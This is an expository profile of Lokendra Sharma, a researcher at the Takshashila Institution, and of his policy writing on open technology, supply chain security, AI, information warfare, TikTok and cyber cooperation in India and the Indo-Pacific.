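# Lokendra Sharma, researcher on technology and geopolitics at the Takshashila Institution

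## Training, post and places of publication

Lokendra Sharma is a Staff Research Analyst in the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme at the Takshashila Institution, an independent, non-partisan centre for public policy research and education in Bengaluru, India. According to the institution's profile, *Lokendra Sharma*, his main interests are technology policy, cybersecurity, the governance of cyberspace and the internet, and the broader links between technology and politics, including nuclear developments. He follows the Indo-Pacific most closely. Most of his publications are newspaper and magazine columns and policy papers about choices facing the Indian government. He began publishing on artificial intelligence in 2025, and a brief of May 2026 deals with AI systems that find software flaws.

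### The institution and its technology programme

The High-Tech Geopolitics Programme studies the geopolitics of technology from the standpoint of India's national interest. Pranay Kotasthane, Takshashila's deputy director, chairs the programme, and Nitin Pai, who co-founded the institution, is its director. The programme's premise, according to Takshashila's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*, is that states are competing for dominance in technologies such as AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and telecommunications, while developing countries try to build their own capabilities. Its researchers advise on how India should respond, weighing growth and security against ethics and the need for international cooperation. Because their advice is for one government, a policy that helps India can count as good even if it somewhat harms others.

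The programme has five areas of focus. Its researchers study the whole artificial intelligence chain, from data and computing power to models and applications, looking for opportunities for India. A project called Siliconpolitik covers semiconductors, the materials that go into them and the wider electronics industry. Work on strategic minerals deals largely with rare earths, where the researchers see a chance for India to become a global supplier. A smaller initiative covers quantum and other high-speed computing.

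The remaining area is open technology, meaning software, hardware, data, standards and networks that anyone may use and build on. Takshashila's researchers value it chiefly because they think it helps a country gain what they call techno-strategic autonomy, the ability to make its own technology choices without another state or company being able to cut it off. They also expect it to improve growth and skills.

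Sharma works on only some of these subjects. Open technology is a recurring theme, partly in joint work with Kotasthane. Colleagues wrote the semiconductor studies whose authorship is on record, and none of the twenty pieces in Sharma's section of the Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* is about chips. The most frequent subjects in that section, cybersecurity and nuclear energy, have no heading of their own among the programme's five. Sharma was already working on cybersecurity and interested in nuclear energy as a doctoral student.

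### Doctoral research on cyberspace

Sharma did that research at the National Institute of Advanced Studies (NIAS), on the campus of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. The industrialist J.R.D. Tata initiated the institute, which dates from 1988, to train scholars, managers and leaders across disciplines, according to NIAS's *Doctoral Programmes*. NIAS's *Annual Report 2023-24* lists 1 September 2020 as Sharma's joining date and D Suba Chandran as his supervisor. He was in the programme in Science, Technology and International Relations, part of the School of Conflict and Security Studies. Partner universities award the doctorates of NIAS students, and the partner for Sharma's thesis on internet governance was the University of Trans-Disciplinary Health Sciences and Technology.

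According to the annual report, students who entered in 2023 spent their first semester on coursework, including compulsory courses in qualitative and quantitative methods and in research ethics. In the second semester, they took a qualifying examination before registering for the degree. Doctoral students then present their progress to the whole institute at a colloquium each January.

NIAS has given Sharma's thesis two titles. The title is "Technology and International Relations: India's Approaches to Cyberspace and Internet Governance" in the annual report and "Technology and International Relations: A Case Study of Cyberspace and Artificial Intelligence" in the doctoral programme's list of students. The first describes a study of India's policy, while the second describes a comparison of two technologies and does not mention India.

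The list doesn't show which title came first, so it is unclear whether AI was an early interest that Sharma set aside or a later addition. The list accompanies the call for applicants for 2026-27 but still includes a student who received a doctorate in May 2023, so an entry may be several years old. Either title would have suited the doctoral programme, which NIAS describes in *Science, Technology and International Relations* as currently focused on cyber and AI. The programme started a fortnightly publication, *STIR*, in June 2021.

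No public record shows whether Sharma has completed the doctorate. The annual report lists him among the students still working on theirs in March 2024, and NIAS still listed him as a doctoral student in November 2025. He did not speak at NIAS's student colloquium in January 2026, although several students who had joined on the same day as him in 2020 did. This is weak evidence of his status, because a student may miss a colloquium after submitting or abandoning a thesis, or because of a scheduling conflict. NIAS requires doctoral applicants to have a postgraduate degree, but neither its listings nor Takshashila's profiles name Sharma's earlier degrees.

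In May 2022 the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published Sharma's "Four internets: data, geopolitics, and the governance of cyberspace", a review of the book *Four Internets* by Kieron O'Hara and Wendy Hall (Oxford University Press, 2021). RePEc, an index of academic papers, lists the review on pages 249–250 of the journal.

O'Hara and Hall set out to explain how internet governance keeps the network from breaking up into a "Splinternet" of separate networks. According to the summary reproduced in The Living Library's *Four Internets*, their explanation centers on four opposing ideologies about how data should flow. Many others are conceivable, but these four became prominent because technical standards put them into practice and powerful political entities support them.

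The Silicon Valley Open Internet dates back to the network's pioneers in the 1960s and emphasizes openness and the efficient movement of data. The Brussels Bourgeois Internet, exemplified by the European Union, is based primarily on human rights and legal administration. The other two are the DC Commercial Internet and the Beijing Paternal Internet. India is not among the four. The thesis, as titled in the annual report, was about India's approach to the same questions.

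The contributor note to the review describes Sharma as a PhD candidate at NIAS working on technology and international politics, with a focus on cyberspace. It also lists nuclear issues, arms control and disarmament, climate change and Indian foreign policy as interests. His current Takshashila profile still lists cyberspace first and includes nuclear matters, but omits climate change and arms control.

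### At Takshashila since 2024

Sharma was writing for Takshashila by late 2024. The institution does not publish his starting date, but the oldest columns it lists for him are about events of that autumn. One discusses the claims made for nuclear energy around COP29, the United Nations climate conference of November 2024. Another, written with his colleague Arindam Goswami, discusses the Indian stockbroker Zerodha's pledge of $1 million for open-source software.

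Sharma's first title at the Takshashila Institution was Research Analyst, which his profile there still gave in September 2025. By November the institution had changed it to Staff Research Analyst. He was probably promoted between those months, though it could have been earlier, because profiles are not always updated promptly. South Asian Voices, an online magazine on South Asian security, still gave the old title on its author page for him in June 2026. That same month, Takshashila's programme page listed him as a Staff Research Analyst, which is the most recent evidence of his post. Takshashila's policy school also lists him among its faculty, under the earlier title.

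Sharma also writes a weekly newsletter, *Beyond Citations*, which Takshashila describes as grounding important developments in technology in foundational scholarship. It was running by November 2025, but the profile from earlier that year does not mention it. The scholarly approach suits someone who came to policy analysis from a doctoral programme. His newspaper columns, by contrast, mostly start from a news event and end with advice to the government.

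Takshashila publishes Sharma's shorter commentary on its site. Recent posts on Sharma's profile include "Why connected buses and cars worry the West", "Why EU's norm startup is struggling" and a piece on the definitions used by MeitY, India's ministry of electronics and information technology. Another post, on the Chagos Islands, is more about the Indo-Pacific than technology.

### Outlets and co-authors

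Takshashila's commentary list has twenty pieces by Sharma, roughly two a month from late 2024 to about September 2025. He wrote thirteen of them alone. The newest is a column on the search monopoly case against Google, in which a US court ruled on remedies that September. The table counts the pieces by outlet and includes the joint research projects on his Takshashila profile.

| Outlet | Pieces | Co-authors |
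|---|---|---|
| Moneycontrol, a financial news site | 12 | Pranay Kotasthane (1), Shambhavi Naik (1) |
| India's World, a foreign policy magazine | 4 | Pranay Kotasthane, Ashwin Prasad, Karthik Bappanad, Avinash Shet (1 each) |
| South Asian Voices | 1 | none |
| StratNews Global, a strategic affairs site | 1 | none |
| Deccan Herald, a Bengaluru newspaper | 1 | Arindam Goswami |
| South Asian Futures Fellowship | 1 | none |
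| Takshashila's own research series | 3 joint projects | Nitin Pai, Avinash Shet, Arindam Goswami (1 each) |

Takshashila's programme page also lists an article in the *Indian Public Policy Review*, "Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions", without naming its author.

Sharma wrote ten of his twelve Moneycontrol columns alone and each of his four essays in India's World with a co-author. The Moneycontrol columns are therefore the best starting point for his individual views. The proposals in India's World, including one for an international initiative on open technology, are as much his co-authors' as his own.

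Five of the twenty pieces are mainly about cybersecurity and four about nuclear energy. The rest range widely, and several don't fit into an established line of research. The column on the Google case argues that the court's judgement emboldens the largest technology companies and leaves developing countries, including India, worse off. Another, on payments, argues that cryptocurrencies have for more than a decade formed a decentralised system parallel to the global financial network, which a few intermediaries dominate. Sharma thinks the two could now converge, because Donald Trump is promoting stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency) and Mastercard is adopting blockchain, the shared ledger on which such tokens run.

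In a third column, Sharma and Shambhavi Naik assess One Nation One Subscription, an Indian government scheme that buys access to academic journals for public institutions. They approve of the aim but doubt that journal access alone will help colleges in smaller cities produce research, and they call for a broader approach to those institutions.

Only one of the twenty, the StratNews Global article, has AI as its main subject.

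## Open technology, supply chains and India's place in AI, 2024 to 2025

India relies on foreign hardware and software even in sectors such as telecoms and power. From October 2024 Sharma wrote several pieces, most with colleagues, about how the country should handle that dependence. He advises India to build on technology that no one can withdraw and to keep working with foreign partners while they are willing, rather than try to make everything itself. He would save the strictest checks for equipment whose failure would harm the whole country.

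### The Open Technology Maitri

In early 2025, Sharma and Kotasthane proposed an Open Technology Maitri ("friendship") in *Towards techno-strategic autonomy*, published in India's World. The Biden administration had just issued its AI diffusion framework, which limited exports of advanced AI chips and models. The framework put the US and 18 close allies in the top tier, adversaries such as China and Russia in the bottom tier, and India in the middle tier with most of the world, where its buyers faced quotas and licences. China, meanwhile, was blocking exports of tunnel-boring machines to India and keeping Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, from sending equipment and Chinese engineers to its Indian plants. Sharma and Kotasthane saw these restrictions as a warning that a country relying on proprietary technology from a few suppliers can get caught in the conflict between the US and China.

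They propose an India-led initiative to benefit developing countries. They call it "multistakeholder", an internet governance term for arrangements that include companies, engineers and civil society groups alongside governments. Sharma repeated their definition in a 2025 FOSS United talk proposal, *Why 'Open Technology Maitri' is a solution for supply chain warfare*. The Maitri would advance "legal and policy pathways" for developing countries to deploy and adopt open technology, so it would presumably work more on laws and government purchasing than on writing software. The definition doesn't specify the member states or who would pay.

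In the talk proposal, Sharma traces two problems to proprietary technology. In the first, which he calls supply chain warfare, states cut off each other's access to technology. The second is supply chain security, the danger that someone tampers with a product before it reaches the buyer, as Israel did with the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024.

Open technology protects users better against supply cut-offs than against tampering. The owner of a proprietary program can stop supplying it, and the owner's government can order it to. Anyone who already has a copy of open-source code can keep using and changing it, so an export ban has much less effect. *Heads you win, tails I lose*, a later India's World essay from Sharma's programme, similarly argues that open technologies are harder to confine to particular countries. But publishing a pager's design would not have revealed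 explosives hidden in the finished devices. Open code is easier to inspect, but someone still has to inspect it, and Sharma says that developing countries lack the capacity to secure their supply chains.

Takshashila researchers had already drawn up more detailed plans for India alone in *Open Tech Strategy for India*, which recommends that government buyers put open-source software first and that a central office coordinate its use across departments. It also recommends grants for open-source chip-design tools. *Digital Strategic Autonomy*, published by India's World, has since extended the Maitri idea beyond developing countries by arguing for a joint version between India and the European Union.

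### The missing chips

A company can download an open AI model for free, but it needs advanced processors to train or run it, and India depends on foreign suppliers for those. According to Global Policy's *Becoming “Global AI garage” or “Digital colony?”* (2025), this dependence, together with reactive policymaking, could turn India into a digital colony.

Events in 2025 support the objection on hardware. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion framework within months, but open-source software would not have raised India's chip quota while the rules stood. China also restricted exports of rare earths, which electric motors need. Sharma and Kotasthane (2026) report in *India has Leverage Against the US and China* that the shortage halved Bajaj Auto's production of Chetak electric scooters in July 2025 compared with a year earlier.

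Events in 2026 favour Sharma's position on AI models. The US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, days after reports that India had secured access. It later reversed the order. A government can cut off access to a model that runs on a company's servers, but not to an open model that someone in India has already downloaded.

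*Heads you win, tails I lose* also proposes open technology for hardware. India could work with Europe on an alternative to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and could support open alternatives to proprietary chip-design tools. These projects would make it easier to switch chip suppliers or design chips in India, but someone would still have to manufacture the chips.

The Indian government has meanwhile sought secure supplies by joining Pax Silica, a US-led grouping for trusted technology supply chains. Outlook India's *Will India Join The AI High Table With Pax Silica?* warns that membership ties India more tightly to a country that increasingly uses export controls as a policy tool. The Mythos order affected India despite its membership. Companies made many commitments to build data centres in India after the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026)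 pointed to constraints on water, energy and the electricity grid. It also reported that open source was a popular theme at the summit, where speakers presented it as a tool for sovereignty and for catching up in AI.

By September 2026 Sharma and Kotasthane had added a more confrontational answer to dependence. They argue that India already has leverage, which they define as the ability to withstand heavy losses while remaining willing to inflict losses on others. They say India should act where the other country is more exposed than India and where the damage would cause political trouble there. Against the US, their options include a regulator that could hold up American companies' mergers, as China's does, and a tariff on California almonds. They would be more careful with the 2,100-plus centres that multinationals run in India for research and other work, because India would also suffer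 if those companies left.

### Paying for open-source software

Open-source projects also need money, a problem Sharma had taken up before the Maitri. In late 2024 Goswami and Sharma wrote *Private sector push for India's open source challenge* for Deccan Herald, about the stockbroker Zerodha's new fund, which offers projects anywhere in the world between $10,000 and $100,000 each. Zerodha's reason is commercial, since its trading platform is built on open-source software and depends on that software surviving. Goswami and Sharma cite a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend about $8.8 trillion to build in-house the open-source software they now use. Writing the widely used programs once would cost only $4.15 billion. Most of the value therefore comes from sharing, and a company can benefit without contributing.

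They propose changing that incentive with a tax credit for companies that maintain essential open-source projects. Companies could trade the credits on an exchange, so those with little tax to pay could still gain by selling them. They also suggest that smaller companies in the same industry set up a joint foundation. The column doesn't explain who would decide which projects are essential, and the value of the credits would depend on that decision.

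Zerodha kept its promise for the first year. It paid out $325,000 and then $675,000, and urged India to create a sovereign fund for open-source software, according to Open Source For You's *Zerodha Announces Final $675,000 Tranche For Global Open Source Projects* (2025).

### Sorting imports by risk

Sharma and Kotasthane first wrote about supply chain security in *The Hindu* in October 2024. They set out a full framework in mid-2025, in a Moneycontrol column and in CFO India's *Building Resilient Supply Chains in a Fragmented World* (2025). Companies first arranged their supply chains for efficiency ("just in time"), then for resilience ("just in case"). They write that governments now want supply chains "just to be secure". Making everything at home would be safer but would damage the economy, while importing without checks would do the reverse, so Sharma and Kotasthane sort products by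 the kind of harm each could do.

The first step in Sharma and Kotasthane's sorting is to identify the main risk, which may be espionage, sabotage or the loss of what they call cognitive autonomy, meaning people's freedom to think without outside manipulation. For a smartphone, the main risk is espionage. The next step is to ask whether banning Chinese parts would remove that risk. They think it wouldn't, because a determined attacker can exploit flaws in a phone from any country, and securing all consumer electronics would be a huge task with low returns.

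They therefore recommend "trust but verify" for the phone's hardware. Before the phone goes on sale, inspectors would map where its parts come from, test it for vulnerabilities and certify it. Random or periodic audits would follow. For software, the government would teach users better security habits.

Mobile network equipment would face much stricter rules, because an attacker could use it to sabotage a whole sector. India would ban Chinese components from it altogether and apply "zero trust" to every other supplier. Sharma and Kotasthane want criteria for each critical sector modelled on a 2021 directive, which requires Indian telecom companies to buy only from manufacturers that meet the government's trusted-source criteria. They would keep strict limits on Chinese involvement in social media to protect cognitive autonomy, a concern Sharma also raises in a column on TikTok. The sorting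 excludes defence and intelligence equipment, which would need the strongest checks at purchase and monitoring throughout its use. A new technical office under the National Cyber Security Coordinator would run the system.

Sharma and Kotasthane call the framework country-agnostic, although it bans one country's components by name. They mean that checks must cover the entire supply chain, since China could plant a flaw in a product that contains no Chinese parts. A harder problem is that one product can carry several risks. They discuss internet-connected cars alongside smartphones as an espionage risk, but someone who can take over a car remotely could also crash it. The Lebanese pagers were simple electronics that Israel turned into weapons. Pagers bought for an armed force would get the strictest checks under the framework's exception for defence, but the same pagers sold to hospitals might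 not.

### Whether AI is India's "Y2K moment"

In the late 1990s, companies around the world hired Indian programmers to fix software that stored years as two digits and might fail in 2000. This "Y2K" work helped Indian IT companies win customers abroad, and Indian officials and executives still use the term for similar opportunities. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, used it at a summit in New Delhi in 2025. He saw an opportunity for the IT industry to deploy AI at scale in government and business, according to ThePrint's *Y2K moment, India looking to lead the global AI race* (2025).

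In *AI is not India's Y2K Moment*, a StratNews Global column from around the middle of the same year, Sharma rejects the comparison. In his summary of the column, he calls the differences fundamental but doesn't list them. One clear difference is that competing in AI takes not only programmers but also chips and computing power, which India has to get largely from abroad. Fixing dates took programmers, whom India had in large numbers, and the customers already owned the code. But Krishnan's claim is narrower than the one Sharma denies, because Indian companies could do well installing AI systems for customers even if India never competes in building the most advanced ones.

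Krishnan and Sharma both see a leading role for India in the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Krishnan would pursue it through computing power, foundational models, skills and cooperation among democracies. Sharma thinks it depends on India prioritising open software and hardware for AI. The Maitri helps explain why. Most developing countries were in the same export tier as India, and India could offer them open tools without US approval. It is unclear whether India has enough to offer. The Wire's *A summit to follow, not lead* warns of a future in which India uses AI systems designed elsewhere while its leaders talk about leadership to audiences at home.

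### Collaboration over self-sufficiency

Sharma and Ashwin Prasad wrote *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans* for India's World in mid-2025, after the Trump administration had scrapped the diffusion framework and threatened tariffs on iPhones made in India. They concluded that India can't treat the US as its only reliable technology partner. They also predicted that export controls on AI would return in another form, as they did with the 2026 order on Mythos.

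Sharma and Prasad argue that India should collaborate more with other countries, and soon, so that it can develop basic strengths "while it still can", before others restrict its access to technology. They base this on India's experience of technology denial regimes, the export controls and sanctions by which some states keep a technology from others. *Heads you win, tails I lose* describes in more detail how India faced the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which does the same for missiles. India withstood both partly because its scientists had already learned the basics by working with Canada, the US, the Soviet Union and France.

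A supporter of self-sufficiency could look at the same history and credit India's later progress to having to manage alone. The two readings are compatible, since early help may have made the later independence possible. But Sharma and Prasad's advice depends on other countries being willing to share advanced AI, and they may not stay willing for long.

### The Technopolitik survey

Shet and Sharma (2025), in *Technopolitik*, asked the public about many of these choices. Their survey was open for two months in late 2024 and drew 502 anonymous responses. Anyone could answer, and the researchers did not select a sample. People from the private sector gave 40.2% of the responses, and members of the defence and security forces gave 21.5%. The table gives the two most common answers to each of the ten questions.

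| Subject | Most common answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for technology development | Collaborate with the US, UK and France, 43.8% | Develop indigenous technology, 36.1% |
| Most important source of national power | Economic power, 35.6% | Talent, 21.7% |
| Technology talent | Improve the market and investment climate, 53.4% | Agree temporary migration with Western countries, 24.9% |
| Key partner for critical technologies | US, 45.4% | Israel, 20.5% |
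| Model for AI regulation | Japan's focus on people and AI education, 35.7% | The EU's risk-based rules, 30.3% |
| Semiconductors | Build fabrication plants, 49.8% | Start design companies, 44.8% |
| Foreign disinformation in elections | A risk that regulation and awareness can reduce, 46.2% | A risk that is difficult to combat, 43.0% |
| Foreign technology in critical sectors | Sector-specific controls, 53.4% | Supply chain policy and international cooperation, 31.3% |
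| Genetically modified crops | Allow with strict regulation and testing, 52.6% | Allow only selected crops, 25.5% |
| Space | State agency and private companies compete, 60.8% | State agency does research, companies launch, 26.7% |

The answers on foreign technology fit Sharma's own framework well, but those on collaboration are less clear. Shet and Sharma write that a majority favoured collaboration, but the figure was 43.8%, and it led indigenous technology by only 39 respondents. The survey's wording may also have helped collaboration. It described collaboration as a path to "rapid technological development" and indigenous technology as worth having "even if it is not the best in class".

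In *It's the economy, stupid*, published in India's World, Sharma and Shet present their survey results as showing how "Indians believe" the country should navigate technology geopolitics. The survey can't support that claim because its respondents were self-selected, and more than a fifth of them came from the defence and security forces, a far higher share than in the population. Results for single groups are weaker still. For example, the 36.7% of government respondents who preferred temporary migration agreements were eleven people. The support for the US also predates Donald Trump's return to office and the tariffs and export controls that followed.

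### Spreading technology and inventing it

*Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions* (Sharma and Goswami, 2025) reviews a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding about why some great powers overtake others. Ding argues that how widely a country spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, matters more than whether it dominates innovation in a few leading industries, which is the usual explanation. General-purpose technologies can raise productivity in almost every industry. The article appeared in the *Indian Public Policy Review*, and Takshashila lists it without an author.

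Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it trained many mechanics, while France trained an elite of engineers. In the second, Germany made the chemical breakthroughs, but the US taught engineering more widely. Between 1870 and 1913 the American economy grew 5.3 times while Britain's grew 2.2 times. Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely in the US. Japan's annual growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) then fell from 2.4% in 1983–1991 to 0.2% in the 1990s.

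Sharma and Goswami accept most of this but think Ding is too quick to dismiss the idea that foreign threats drive innovation. Ding treats Japan and the US as having faced similar dangers, but the US was in a global contest with the Soviet Union, while Japan faced regional threats.

Sharma and Goswami then apply the theory to India, which has spread a general-purpose technology before. Its software industry employed 160,000 people in 1997, and the wider IT sector employed more than five million in 2024. The figures come from different sources and, they say, are not strictly comparable. They want India to spread AI too, by training many more people in it and developing open-source models, which they consider better suited to wide use than proprietary ones. They acknowledge that this could lead to job losses and draw money away from other technologies.

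Unlike Ding, they want India to pursue breakthroughs in AI as well as diffusion. Trade barriers are rising, so India can't count on buying what others invent. Diffusion also takes decades, and they expect leading industries to bring benefits sooner. Japan's lead in such industries brought fast growth that didn't last, which is a reason for caution about this argument. The article doesn't say how a country with limited public money should divide it between breakthroughs and diffusion.

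Sharma and Goswami's May 2025 paper for the Takshashila Institution, *A case for establishing Special Science Zones in India*, proposes research hubs with their own rules, modelled on the special economic zones that India uses to attract business. The paper starts from India's low spending on research and development, about 0.7% of GDP compared with 2.4% in China and 3.5% in the US. Foreign scientists and Indians returning from abroad could get a ten-year visa, followed by renewal or citizenship if they wanted it. They would pay no income tax for three years and half the usual amount for the next seven.

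Inside a zone, private companies could receive government research grants, and the usual rules on government purchasing would not apply. The government could also pay a project's actual costs plus a fee, which suits research because no one can price it accurately in advance. Parliament would pass a law to set up the zones, and a body of scientists, officials and business representatives would govern them. The zones would start with research close to commercial use, to attract companies, and could add basic science later. Sharma and Goswami suggest that if India could not offer good enough living conditions, it could place zones in partner countries and share the revenue and intellectual property.

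The zones could help India invent more, but they would do little to spread its inventions. According to Ding, France fell behind Britain with a system that concentrated knowledge among a few excellent engineers. The zones would therefore need the wider AI training that Sharma and Goswami recommended two months earlier.

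## Cyber security, information warfare and nuclear energy, 2025 to early 2026

Sharma and Kotasthane's supply chain framework treats social media as a separate case because the main risk there is manipulation. Sharma has held this view since at least October 2024, when he argued in *Looking beyond privacy and platform governance* that influence operations matter more than privacy or how platforms are run. Their effects are long-lasting and people rarely notice them. He thinks liberal democracies are especially vulnerable to them.

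### Information warfare

In *Hacking Minds, Manipulating Machines*, Sharma and Pai (2025) define information warfare as the use of information to influence decisions for a political purpose, with or without force. Propaganda, spying and censorship all qualify. Advertising differs from propaganda because its aim is mainly commercial.

They divide information warfare into three elements. Cognitive warfare targets minds directly, as Russian disinformation does in Europe. Cyber warfare targets machines to affect minds, as in a 2020 attack on India's power grid that they attribute to China. Physical attacks, such as terrorism, can have the same effect on a population. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant, combined all three.

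Sharma and Pai also describe four levels that an attacker can target. The lowest is networks and sensors, which an attacker reaches by hacking. The second is how a country's leaders weigh their choices, and most operations aim there because results come fairly quickly. The third is what a society thinks about one subject, such as immigration, and the highest is its whole understanding of reality. Changing the higher levels takes longer but achieves more. Pai had published both the definition and the four levels in 2024, so they are better evidence of his thinking than of Sharma's.

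Their most detailed case is Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, based in St Petersburg, used bots on Facebook and Twitter to polarise voters and weaken their trust in the election. Russian military intelligence also stole emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign and spread them through WikiLeaks, and Donald Trump made them a central theme of his campaign.

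It is much less clear that any of this changed votes. Sharma and Pai cite a 2023 study in *Nature Communications* that found no meaningful relationship between seeing Twitter posts from Russian accounts and people's attitudes or voting. They object that the study left out other platforms, the stolen emails and the effect of news about the interference itself. This objection is fair, but it shows only that the total effect is unknown. Sharma's claim that influence operations matter more than privacy needs stronger evidence.

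Sharma and Pai's definition of information warfare covers withholding information for a political purpose, but they don't apply it evenly. They write that Pakistan spread false claims during its fighting with India in May 2025, while India refrained from propaganda and concentrated on managing information at home. That included playing down the loss of Indian fighter jets.

The example also illustrates the problem they end with. A government powerful enough to protect its citizens' cognitive autonomy could use the same power to manipulate them. Sharma and Pai doubt that constitutional safeguards are enough to prevent this but don't propose anything further.

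### Keeping TikTok out of India

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, about two weeks after deadly clashes on the border with China. Some of the apps had returned by early 2025. In a March 2025 column, *Why India should keep out TikTok in the age of information warfare*, Sharma argued that TikTok should stay banned because its owner, ByteDance, could adjust the algorithm to promote or bury content as the Chinese Communist Party wished. Protecting users' data would not remove that risk. Sharma and Pai add that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist with intelligence work.

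Sharma returned to the subject that August, when the Trump administration was declining to enforce a US law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. In *#129 Trump's TikTok Shenanigans*, he wrote that India should keep its own ban whatever the US did. The Indian government had no plans to lift the ban at the time, and PCQuest quoted an IT ministry statement denying rumours that it had unblocked the app.

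The case for the ban depends on what ByteDance could do, and Sharma and Pai give no example of the company manipulating what Indian users saw. A government might still reasonably act before it has proof, because outsiders would struggle to detect small changes to an algorithm.

The best argument against relying on a ban is that it deals with only one company. Sharma and Pai themselves write that Elon Musk turned X into an echo chamber for Trump's movement and used it to support right-wing causes abroad. Nachiappan (2023) argues in *India's Tryst with TikTok* that there is no real substitute for a privacy law, which would apply to every platform. There is also a commercial argument for letting TikTok back under strict conditions. Basis Point Insight's *Between Washington and Beijing, Can India Script Its TikTok Future?* makes the point that the ban leaves short video to Western companies and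 gives up a bargaining chip.

Sharma worries most that a company could promote or hide political content, and a privacy law would not prevent that. India would also need rules on algorithms, which inspectors would find hard to enforce. Unlike X, ByteDance has legal obligations to a government with which India has a border dispute. Sharma's case for keeping TikTok out is therefore reasonable, but the ban does little for cognitive autonomy in general, since Indians still get their news feeds from American companies whose algorithms they can't inspect.

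### Operation Sindoor and India's cyber defences

In May 2025 India launched Operation Sindoor, attacking sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-occupied Kashmir after gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Sharma and Karthik Bappanad studied the hacking that accompanied the campaign in *Dissecting the Cyber Aspect of Operation Sindoor*, published in India's World. They concluded that India's defences largely held and that its critical infrastructure stayed resilient. They credited this mainly to strength India had built over years, and only partly to extra alertness during those weeks.

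Maharashtra state's cyber crime department counted more than 10 million intrusion attempts after the Pahalgam killings. It also blamed seven hacking groups for over 1.5 million attacks on critical infrastructure websites, but only 150 of those attacks succeeded. Sharma and Bappanad treat these numbers with caution because "intrusion attempt" is a very broad category and most of the reported attacks were simple ones, such as phishing, defacing websites or flooding them with traffic.

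That caution also weakens their conclusion, because if the attackers rarely tried anything sophisticated, the episode is weak evidence of how India would cope with an attack designed to shut down a power grid. Sharma and Bappanad expect China to pose a much harder test and want India to prepare for it.

Three months later, India's armed forces released their first public doctrine for cyberspace operations. In *Hits and misses of India's new joint cyber doctrine*, Sharma praises the doctrine's support for a larger private sector role and its attention to audits and supply chain security. According to Security Risks, the doctrine also recommends training and cooperation with friendly countries, and would bring civilian and military work closer together. Sharma finds it weaker on quantum technologies and information warfare. The weakness on information warfare matters more if he and Pai are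 right that hacking is often a means of influencing people.

Civilian products can also create military risks. The Takshashila Institution's *Why connected buses and cars worry the West* (2025) says Denmark and Norway were investigating whether the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, or someone else, could remotely disable its electric buses. The US has banned Chinese and Russian connected-car technology from the 2027 model year. The post compares these fears with the earlier campaign against Huawei's network equipment and predicts more restrictions in the West later this decade.

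The post does not say what India should do. The Nordic concern is sabotage, which Sharma and Kotasthane treat much more strictly than espionage in their framework. A city that depends on buses from one manufacturer could lose its public transport in a single attack, so buses probably belong in the same category as telecom equipment, even if private cars do not.

### Cyber cooperation through the Quad

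UN member states agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace. No one can enforce them, and compliance has been patchy. In a July 2025 essay for South Asian Voices, Sharma proposes that the Quad, the grouping of India, the United States, Japan and Australia, put four of them into practice. These cover protecting critical infrastructure, helping states that ask for assistance, securing supply chains and reporting software flaws.

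The Quad's members would first agree among themselves on common standards for critical infrastructure and incident reporting. They would share the flaws they know about with each other, and then with the world. Sharma extended this idea in 2026 to flaws found by AI. The Quad's work on supply chain security has mostly concerned software, and he would add hardware, with a network of trusted suppliers and regular inspections.

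Sharma also wants a joint body drawn from the four countries' computer emergency response teams, the official units that handle cyberattacks. It would help states across the Indo-Pacific after attacks on their critical infrastructure. Its work would cover recovery, investigation and training, but not retaliation. Sharma thinks this limit would make it easier for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to cooperate, because ASEAN is wary of openly antagonising China.

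He identifies the US as the largest obstacle. Since 2018 its strategy has been to "defend forward" by disrupting opponents' capabilities before they attack. China could mistake such an operation for preparation to destroy its infrastructure. Japan has passed a law on pre-emptive cyber defence and Australia is developing offensive capabilities, so India is increasingly alone in its restraint.

Sharma asks the US to reconsider this strategy, but it is unlikely to do so for the sake of voluntary norms. In a column earlier that year, he had observed that the Trump administration was shifting its cyber resources from Russia to China. Sharing software flaws would also be difficult, because US agencies keep some secret to use against adversaries. The joint response body looks more achievable, because the members could create it without giving up any weapons.

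### Whether a South Asian scheme could work

Sharma makes a more modest proposal in *Cybersecurity Cooperation in South Asia*, written in spring 2025 for the South Asian Futures Fellowship. South Asian countries have similar weaknesses and attackers cross their borders easily, but political tensions limit cooperation. He proposes a joint mechanism for "non-strategic" cyber incidents and an advisory body that would work by consensus. His models are the European Union and ASEAN.

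Leaving out strategic incidents is sensible, since neither India nor Pakistan would share information about military networks. They would still have plenty of ordinary cybercrime to discuss. ASEAN (2026) covers ransomware, online scams and data breaches in its cybersecurity strategy for 2026–2030, all of which also affect South Asia.

It is hard to decide which incidents are non-strategic. When hackers disrupted the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a major public hospital in Delhi, in 2022, the victims could see the damage at once but could not tell whether criminals or a state had caused it. A mechanism that waited to find out would act too late, while one that acted immediately might ask India to hand evidence to the government it suspected. The May 2025 fighting made this harder. Allison Pytlak writes in the Stimson Center's *India-Pakistan Cyber Skirmishes and the Challenge of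 Attribution* that the crisis showed how cyber operations are becoming part of military combat in the region.

In an article, the Pakistani think tank CISS supports "Track 1.5" talks on cyber security, in which officials meet with outside experts, but blames the long-running disputes on "Indian aggression and stubbornness". *US-India-Pakistan cyber cooperation will be limited* (2021) describes deep mistrust between India and Pakistan but says any success on cyber security could encourage cooperation on other subjects.

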